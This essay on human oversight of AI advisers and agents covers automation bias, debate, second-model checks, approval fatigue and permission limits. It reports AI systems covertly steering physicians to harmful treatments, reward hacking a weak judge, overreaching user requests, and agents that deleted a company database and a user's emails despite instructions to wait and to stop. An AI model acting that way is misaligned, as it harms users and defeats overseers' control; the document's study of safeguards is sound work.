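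Now suppose an update raises the system's typical error to 30 days. The right weight falls to 0.2. If the manager can't detect the change, she will keep using 0.9, and her forecasts will be worse than if she had no adviser. A high weight is therefore poor evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even against one's own evidence. Comparing the weights people give to good and bad advice is more informative.

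Older experiments suggest that people usually err in the other direction, by giving advice too little weight. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2005) found that people gave more weight to their own opinions than to an adviser's, and that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. The advice still made their answers more accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, though this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate.

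People can also like an AI adviser without obeying it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants gave similar amounts of money to charity whether they had talked to an AI system, talked to a person, or received no advice. How much to give depends on the giver's own values, so the AI system had no obvious claim to know better. People are more likely to start accepting advice automatically when the adviser has a record of being right about facts.

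### People deciding with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

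The loss came from cases where the AI was better at the task than the person. In those cases, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. One set of experiments found both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by copying its answers. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

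*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. These averages count every error equally, so they could understate the value of supervision. For example, a reviewer who spoiled ten routine answers but prevented one disaster would appear to make performance worse.

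In a medical experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but overturned 38 correct judgements (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make correct judgements more likely to be overturned, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

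In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Calculated from the study's counts, the system's accuracy was 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it.

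The sources affected which advice the physicians accepted. The table covers the cases in which following the system could correct a physician's first answer or make it wrong.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a correct first answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the advice | 76.9% | 65.2% |
| None supports it | 34.0% | 8.0% |

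When the sources seemed to support the system's advice, physicians accepted it nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The figures for wrong advice are imprecise, because they rest on only 48 decisions. Trusting the sources was reasonable, because they were the best evidence the physicians had and the system was right much more often when a source backed it.

Those errors were accidental, but Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate ones in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. In their study, 225 physicians chose treatments for anonymised cases using the same AI model, which was secretly instructed to steer them towards correct choices in some cases and harmful ones in others. Harmful decisions went from rare to common, clinical experience gave no clear protection, and most of the physicians who made such decisions noticed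 nothing unusual. Every physician had the right to overrule the system throughout. This is the most direct evidence that a formal power to decide can fail as a safeguard, though the physicians were working on past cases, without colleagues or a patient in front of them.

### Advanced chess and lost skill

In advanced chess, the human share of the work shrank in stages. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were winning by leaving most of the play to programs and choosing well among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

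A chess player finds out within hours whether overruling the program was a mistake, so players could learn to stop overruling it. A manager who takes an AI system's advice on strategy may never find out whether the advice was good. Chess also has a fixed goal that the program shares with its user. The history of chess programs therefore shows how the human contribution to performance can disappear, but we can learn little from it about the value of having a person check whether the system is pursuing the right goal.

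People who defer to a machine may also lose the skill they would need to supervise it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline.

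### Judging an adviser by its results

People often trust advice they can't check because earlier advice from the same source turned out well. This works only if they see the results and notice what the results imply.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute asked 223 doctors, in two online experiments, to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Before each decision, an AI system classified the patient as more or less likely to respond, and afterwards the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. According to Khusainov's Russian-language report, *Doctors continued to trust faulty AI prompts despite data on recovery* (2026), the doctors often kept following the classification when the outcomes showed that it was wrong. In one experiment, they failed to recognise that the drug had no effect.

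An organisation can check advice better by counting outcomes than by relying on its employees' impressions. The bank could compare its default rates each month, but those only cover the loans it granted. To find out whether the system wrongly rejects good customers, it would have to grant some loans against the system's advice. This is affordable for small loans, where decisions are frequent and the results arrive within a year or two, but the method doesn't help with a merger that a company considers once in a decade.

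An adviser's good record is also evidence only about the conditions in which it gave that advice. The model in Barrit and colleagues' experiment gave good advice under one set of instructions and harmful advice under another. An adviser with bad aims could also behave well until the stakes were high.

People rely on surgeons and engineers whose judgement they cannot assess, but Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives four reasons why relying on software is different. A professional who signs off on a decision has to answer for it. Professionals work slowly enough for audits and meetings to keep up. Outsiders can steer an AI system by planting instructions in documents it reads, which is often easier than manipulating a colleague. And people usually say when they are unsure, while users can learn little about a system's reliability from its tone.

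Some of these differences can be fixed. For example, the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR already accepts liability for its readings. Scale is harder to fix, because a model with a hidden flaw may advise thousands of organisations at once, whereas a surgeon with poor judgement harms only their own patients.

### Breaking an answer into parts

Someone who can't assess a whole answer may be able to assess parts of it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms. The organiser picks a requirement at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule breaks even one requirement, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding the fault, however the AI system justifies the schedule.

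How much random checks help depends on how many errors there are. If a schedule has 200 requirements and breaks 20 of them, 29 random checks will find at least one violation with 95% probability. If it breaks only one, the organiser would have to check 190 different requirements to be equally sure, which is almost as much work as checking them all. Random checks are therefore good at catching careless work but poor at catching a single error, including one that somebody hid on purpose.

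The structure of some problems makes a single error easy to detect. A person can check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. Even if only one entry is wrong, each test has at least a one-half chance of catching it, so five tests miss the error at most one time in 32. Zhang and colleagues describe conditions under which five such tests are reliable enough for a person to accept the answer, although that much effort would not be enough to redo the multiplication.

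People also make mistakes while checking. If the conference organiser carries out each check correctly 99% of the time and rejects the schedule after a single failed check, 29 checks could make her reject a perfect schedule up to a quarter of the time. Splitting can also lose information. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable. In the supplier example, every part of the summary would pass because the fault was an omission.

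### Making AI systems argue

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one, because the opposing system would have a reason to point out flaws and omissions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate between AIs helps people judge answers to scientific and technical questions outside their expertise. In experiments with 507 people, debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges heard from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, their accuracy was about 50%. Each question had two possible answers, so even after a debate the judges did only a little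 better than guessing. Groups using weighted votes reached 65.3%.

Human judges also respond to factors other than the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of an argument shifted verdicts towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

Debate might also help a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one. In Carro and colleagues' tests of this, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

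*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic assessed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested its claims instead of just summarising them. In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging. Further rounds of argument did not improve verdicts any more.

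The weakest judges may do better when advisers cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used debate to train a model, rewarding it for mathematical answers that a weaker model judged correct. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The critic needed a word limit,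 because without one it wrote at length and persuaded the judge to reject almost every answer.

Weaker judges can therefore supervise stronger systems to some extent. But the researchers tested debate on questions with known answers, so they could see when it was failing and adjust it. A company that asks about its own strategy has no known answer to check against. Error rates like those of Carro and colleagues' judges would also be far too high for a decision that could do irreparable harm.

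### Asking a second model

A simpler method is to ask another AI model and investigate only when the two disagree. Suppose that one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If they made their errors independently, both would accept only 0.5%. In general, for error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula to 15 models. One method, which estimated a model's verdict from its internal activity, found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example above, the two models would both accept 2.9% of false claims if they came from the same family and 2.2% if they did not. A second model still helps, but even one from another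 family leaves the figure well above 0.5%. In the paper's tests, same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Adding more models helps less and less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel. Using better models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

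A second opinion is still worth having when it is cheap. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), researchers planted errors in code and documents. One pair of reviews that included a different model found more of the errors than a pair by the same model, but still found only 56.7% of them.

### Asking for consequences that people can test

An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by asking only for answers that are easy to check, such as formal proofs. Other advice may still have consequences people can observe. A company could require its adviser to state what should happen within three months if a proposed strategy is sound. The company would then commit to the full plan only if those things happened.

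The prediction has to be one that would probably fail if the advice were bad. Suppose the company thinks the strategy is equally likely to be good or bad. If the predicted event has a 95% chance of happening under a good strategy and a 90% chance under a bad one, seeing it happen raises the company's confidence in the strategy only from 50% to 51%. If the chance under a bad strategy is instead 20%, the company's confidence rises to 83%. An adviser that chooses its own predictions can choose easy ones, so somebody else should choose the predictions.

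Some advice has no early consequences, or no visible ones until it is too late to change course. An owner who refuses all such advice gives up a use of AI that is probably valuable, since people most want help with questions they can't answer themselves.

### When a person still decides

An organisation can test whether its reviewers decide anything by mixing recommendations it knows are bad with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers approve. If the employee at the bank rejects most of the bad ones and few of the good ones, she has authority over the loans. To do this, she needs some evidence that doesn't come from the system, such as her own knowledge of the customers, as well as time to use it and a manager who won't punish her for sometimes being wrong. If she approves good and bad recommendations alike, the system still decides who gets a loan, even though she signs the approvals.

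In that case the bank should assume that the system holds whatever authority the employee does. It could limit the size of the loans she can approve, just as it would limit a machine that granted loans directly. Otherwise, keeping the AI to advice takes up her time and barely reduces the expected harm from a bad recommendation. It does slow the harm down, because an employee who signs 40 loans a day without reading them can approve at most 40 bad ones a day, while a machine that acts directly might approve thousands. But a bad loan may go unnoticed for a year, and in 250 working days she could sign 10,000 loans.

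## Can a person approve every action?

The bank employee who signs loans without reading them has no good way to judge the advice behind them. Many of agents' actions are much easier to judge. For example, a programmer can usually tell whether an agent should delete a particular file or install a particular program. But a busy agent may ask about hundreds of such actions, and the programmer has other work to do.

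Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It also reports that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving as the requests accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can show

The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are bad. A perfect reviewer would accept 93% of them. Someone who refused 70 requests at random would also accept 93%, but would let through about 65 of the bad ones. You can't tell these two reviewers apart without knowing which requests were bad.

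Attention is likely to fall for other reasons too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite psychological research finding that people make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and don't easily switch to careful thought mid-task. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless requests is therefore less likely to notice that the next one is different. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving requests because they need to get on with their work. Refusing requests may not give a person control either. One practitioner refused several, saw the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

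Some requests also give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the request was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, for example, but the file could contain any instructions. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often approval prevents damage.

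### An experiment with known overreach

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested reviewers on requests whose status the researcher knew. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

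- Some decided on every action.
- Some had an AI model as a first reviewer. It allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- Some set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

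| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| AI model reviews first | 44 | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Participants who decided on every action still approved 40% of the overreaching actions. They had only 18 requests to consider, so fatigue from a long day can't explain this. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

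The AI reviewer flagged every case of overreach, and participants then approved 46% of those cases. Even a reviewer that catches every case therefore gives limited protection if the person who responds to its warnings tends to approve the action.

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach reached them as requests, and they approved 133 of 199. Only 15 cases of overreach ran automatically under an "allow" rule. None of the tasks required private information, so choosing "never" for it wouldn't have prevented any task from being completed, but only ten of the 35 participants did so. They couldn't have known beforehand that the tasks didn't need it, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

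Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so that feeling is a poor guide to safety. The simulation didn't put anyone's real money or messages at risk, and people might be more careful with their own. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, although the original random sample gave a similar result. The gap between standing rules and approving every action is statistically reliable, but the gap between standing rules and the AI reviewer may be due to chance.

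### Six hours of agent work for every hour of human work

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows how much agent work there can be to supervise. Wilmers and colleagues found six agent hours for each employee hour in August 2026, counting only interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Employment Changes Inside Anthropic* (2026), a Korean-language summary. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones, and employee hours are based on a 40-hour week for every employee.

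Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, eliminating all the waiting could speed up a session at most fivefold, cutting ten hours to two. Making the agent twice as fast would only cut the ten hours to nine.

Dropping approval would speed up sessions much less than fivefold, because agents also wait for new instructions and decisions about what to do next, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report on the study. Even an agent with unlimited permissions would need somebody to give it a task. Faster sessions also wouldn't make the company five times as productive, since an employee can work with one agent while another waits. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

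Reading everything their agents produce would be a heavier burden for employees than approving it. It would take non-technical employees half their working week. Hochstein gives the study's weekly figures by department: 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week and, at the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, amounts to more than six million words per person.

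A supervisor could read only the part of an engineer's output that concerns actions with serious consequences. If that were 1% of the output, reading it would take about four hours a week, though finding it and understanding its context would take longer.

The engineers can't have read all the code, but its quality doesn't seem to have suffered. Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code written by hand, where the same person had submitted both in the same month to the same part of the company's software. The Korean summary reports no difference in how often people deleted or reversed the two kinds within 90 days. This suggests that people can supervise reversible work without reading every line, although the comparison misses any fault that nobody noticed within that period.

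Meanwhile, the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents rather than doing the work itself rose from 10% to 22%, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. This management includes writing specifications for groups of agents and getting agents to check each other.

Anthropic is unusual because it makes the model, its employees feel strong pressure to use the model, and the company tripled in size within a year. It also published no raw data from the study. Most accounts departments are probably far from these ratios, but the study shows what happens to review when agents become cheap and plentiful.

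### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this shortage of human attention. A company automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker's wage. Whether anyone checks the result depends on a separate cost:

cost of checking = w × t / S

Here w is the wage of the expert who checks, t is the time until the true result is known, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Experienced people can often judge sooner, but they cost more. An expert who checks twice as fast as another but earns three times as much costs 50% more per check.

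More computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't change any of the three terms in the cost of checking. Suppose machines can cheaply do 70% of all tasks and people can afford to check 40% of all tasks, leaving 30% automated but unchecked. If better machines raise the 70% to 90% and checking doesn't improve, the unchecked share rises to 50%. Companies would still have a reason to automate those tasks, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm.

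Catalini and colleagues expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer too, because beginners gain experience by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Anthropic's hiring fits this prediction. Junior staff fell from 27% of its new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, although the number of technical jobs kept growing.

The model is theoretical, and its pessimism depends on the assumption that people will still have to do the checking. When a check becomes automatic, as with a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as part of doing the task, so the checking that remains is scarce partly by definition. Lean has greatly reduced the work that some checks take, and in mathematics the unchecked share may be shrinking. In the model, unchecked work also adds nothing to useful output. That is too harsh, since a correct reply to a customer is useful even if no employee reads it.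 The argument is most convincing for work whose faults take years to appear.

### Asking people less often

Companies can reduce the time people spend on review by checking only a random sample of actions. This soon reveals frequent mistakes but easily misses a single one. If a person reviews 5% of the actions, one disastrous action has a 95% chance of escaping review.

An alarm directs the person's attention to the actions that seem most dangerous. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block some actions, allow others and send the rest to a person. Nobody reviews the actions the rules allow, so the arrangement depends on the rules sorting actions correctly. Suppose that ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and an alarm catches nine of them but also goes off for 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer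 then receives more than 500 alarms, of which only nine are real, and may learn to dismiss alarms.

Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable with each one, until he catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions. When he reviewed all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When he reviewed only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that sending fewer requests can be safer. The best number of requests remains unknown.

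People may also disagree about which actions should be flagged. Turan had an AI model play reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45.

Another option is to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that do this. It suits the way people already use Claude Code, where they make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to Claude. But people who approve only the plan give up control over how the agent carries it out. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program's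 code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A person approving a plan to "clean up old branches" would not have seen the difference.

Automated approval removes the person from most decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without approval, since users can review such edits and restore earlier versions. A second AI model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and prompts the user. In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn approval off, but not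 as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

For actions that people can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it. This means the user doesn't have to answer every request, but it protects only users who are watching or who notice a mistake while they can still undo it.

All these substitutes let an agent take some actions that no person has decided on, so they give it authority. If a company reviews only the payments that an alarm flags, its agent has authority over every payment the alarm might miss.

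## How much value survives when permissions are narrow, reversible and capped?

A company that can't check every payment an AI agent makes can still limit the damage from a bad one. It can let the agent act without asking, but restrict its permissions so that the most damage it could do with them stays tolerable. Engineers sometimes call this maximum loss the blast radius. The company hopes to keep most of the value of full authority while removing most of the expected harm.

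In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the permissions they need to do their job. The principle limits damage from accidents as well as attacks, so it helps even when nobody knows why a program might go wrong. It is harder to apply to AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that the flexibility that makes agents valuable also tempts developers to give them many tools and passwords at the start.

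### A refund agent with the owner's login

Suppose a small online clothing shop uses an agent to handle refunds. About ten customers a day ask for one, and the average refund is $40. To save time, the owner gives the agent her own login, which lets it:

- pay any sum to anyone from an account that holds $100,000
- read and copy the records of 40,000 customers
- edit or delete every order record
- send email to any address

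Suppose also that each leaked customer record would cost the shop $5 in compensation, and that rebuilding the order records would cost $20,000. The most the agent could cost the shop is then $100,000 + $200,000 + $20,000 = $320,000, although its job is to pay out about $400 a day. The table shows how this maximum loss changes as the owner adds limits one at a time.

| Limit added | Money | Customer data | Order records | Maximum loss |
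|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $320,000 |
| Credential for one order | $48,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Separate workspace for each request | $48,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| Staging and an undo log | $48,000 | $0 | $200 | $48,200 |
| One-day delay before payment | $48,000 | $0 | $200 | $48,200 |
| Cap of $500 a day | $3,500 | $0 | $200 | $3,700 |

### Credentials that cover one task

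A credential is a digital key that a computer checks before it carries out a command. A simple program can give the agent a new credential for each request instead of the owner's login. Each credential expires after 15 minutes and lets the agent read one order, refund up to the order's price to the card used for the purchase, update the order's record and email the customer.

In the worst case, the agent receives a credential for every order still within the 30-day return period. If there are 1,200 such orders at an average of $40, it can refund at most $48,000. It can also reveal the details of 1,200 customers and corrupt 1,200 order records, which would cost about $5 each to restore.

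With this limit, the agent can't handle unusual requests on its own. If a customer's card has expired, the refund has to be sent somewhere else, so the agent drafts the refund and the owner makes the payment. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions in advance into those it may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. In the paper's example, an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital can read charts alone and draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but can never sign the discharge order.

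Nobody knows in general how much useful work narrow, reversible and capped permissions block. *Authorization Architectures* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such limits. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented.

The program that issues credentials should choose the weakest one that works for the agent's task. It would be simpler to give the agent several and ask it to choose, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites tests in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a weaker one had temporarily failed.

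### Separate workspaces

An agent that remembers one customer's address could put it in an email to another. The owner can prevent this by starting each request in a new workspace that contains only the relevant order, and erasing the workspace afterwards. But the agent then can't notice that the same person has made five suspicious claims this month, so another program has to look for such patterns.

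Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the drawbacks of isolation vary. In the chat service Claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers. Very little can be damaged there, but Claude can't reach the files on the user's computer or keep a workspace from one session to the next. Cowork, the agent for office work, runs code in a separate virtual computer on the user's machine, with access only to folders the user has chosen. In the first version, the whole product was unusable if the virtual computer failed to start. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it.

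Isolation can also save time by letting an agent work more independently. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox in which the agent can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. Because the agent could work freely within those limits, permission requests fell by 84%.

### Staging, undo logs and snapshots

With staging, an agent makes its changes in a copy, and a person or another program later releases them to the live system. The shop could hold each day's changes to its order records until the evening, when a program checks that the totals agree. This catches some mistakes, but staff see out-of-date records until the changes are released.

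An undo log records how to reverse each change, so the shop can repair mistakes that get through. The shop has to prepare before the agent acts, because a deletion can destroy the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides each tool into one part that saves what a reversal would need, one that makes the change, and one that can restore the earlier state. If the log works, the cost of spoiled records falls from $6,000 to perhaps $200 of the owner's time.

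A snapshot is simpler because it saves everything as it was at one moment. But if the owner restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday, she also loses two days of genuine orders. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with text files that somebody had edited after the agent did. Restoring the snapshot removed the agent's change but erased the later work every time. A merging method kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

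When an action cannot be exactly reversed, a system may be able to compensate for it, for example by sending a correction after a wrong email. *POLAR* (2026) describes agents that prepare a compensating action for each step and run those actions in reverse order if the job fails. But few agents are set up to do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments.

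### Delays and caps

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The same command deleted the company's backups, which were stored on the same volume. The agent's credentials gave it more access than its task needed, and the hosting provider, Railway, didn't ask for confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before making deletions final.

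Our shop could likewise hold every refund for a day and send the owner a list of what is due. This would barely affect customers, since card refunds often take several days to arrive. If the owner reads the list, she can stop a bad batch before any money leaves. The table still shows no reduction in maximum loss, because she may be ill, on holiday or tired of reading lists, and so may not check it in time.

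A cap works even when nobody is watching. If the payment system refuses to refund more than $500 a day, then

maximum loss of money = daily cap × days until somebody stops the agent

An owner who checks her bank statement once a week can lose $3,500. Checking daily would reduce the possible loss to $500 without limiting the agent any further. Capping the number of refunds would also help, because the agent could otherwise make 500 wrong refunds of $1 each, which would be tedious to correct.

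The cap has no effect on a normal day, when the shop refunds about $400. After Christmas, 30 customers a day may ask for refunds averaging $40. The cap covers 12 of them, and the other 18 have to wait for the owner.

Together the limits reduce the maximum loss by almost 99%, while the agent still makes nearly all the refunds on an ordinary day. The dollar figures are invented, but many jobs likewise use only a small part of the authority that a general login provides. Limits remove much more of the value when the valuable action is large, sudden or unpredictable. A trading agent that occasionally needs to move $10 million within a second can't do so under a $500 cap or a one-day delay.

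### How often the work would stop

Waghmare and Sufi also counted how often different rules would have made an agent stop for approval, using 2,158 recorded runs on test tasks. In 770 of those runs, the agent had successfully completed an ordinary task.

If the agent had needed approval for every change, only 118 of those 770 runs would have gone through without a pause. If it had needed approval only for the most severe actions, 312 would have, which still leaves about six runs in ten interrupted. The looser rule would also have stopped only nine of 29 harmful actions that attackers caused, compared with 18 under the stricter rule.

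The researchers then counted a change as reversible if the system had saved a copy first. This eliminated only one of 1,904 pauses in the ordinary runs, because they applied the rule only to additions to private files, which were rare in these tasks. All these figures come from replaying old records, so they measure how often a person would have to respond, but not how many tasks would fail as a result. They suggest that a company gains more from permissions that let an agent finish routine work unaided than from asking a person at every doubtful step.

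### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

According to Yue, whom Willison (2026) quotes, her inbox was too large for the agent's working memory. The software made room by condensing the earlier conversation, a process called compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost. She sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it. The same setup had worked well when she tried it on a small inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed,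 2026) reports that she called the incident a rookie mistake.

An instruction is part of the text a model works from, so the model may lose it, misread it or give more weight to something else. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness. A read-only credential would have stayed in force through the compaction because the email service would have enforced it. Yue would have had the small inconvenience of granting another permission once she approved the suggestions.

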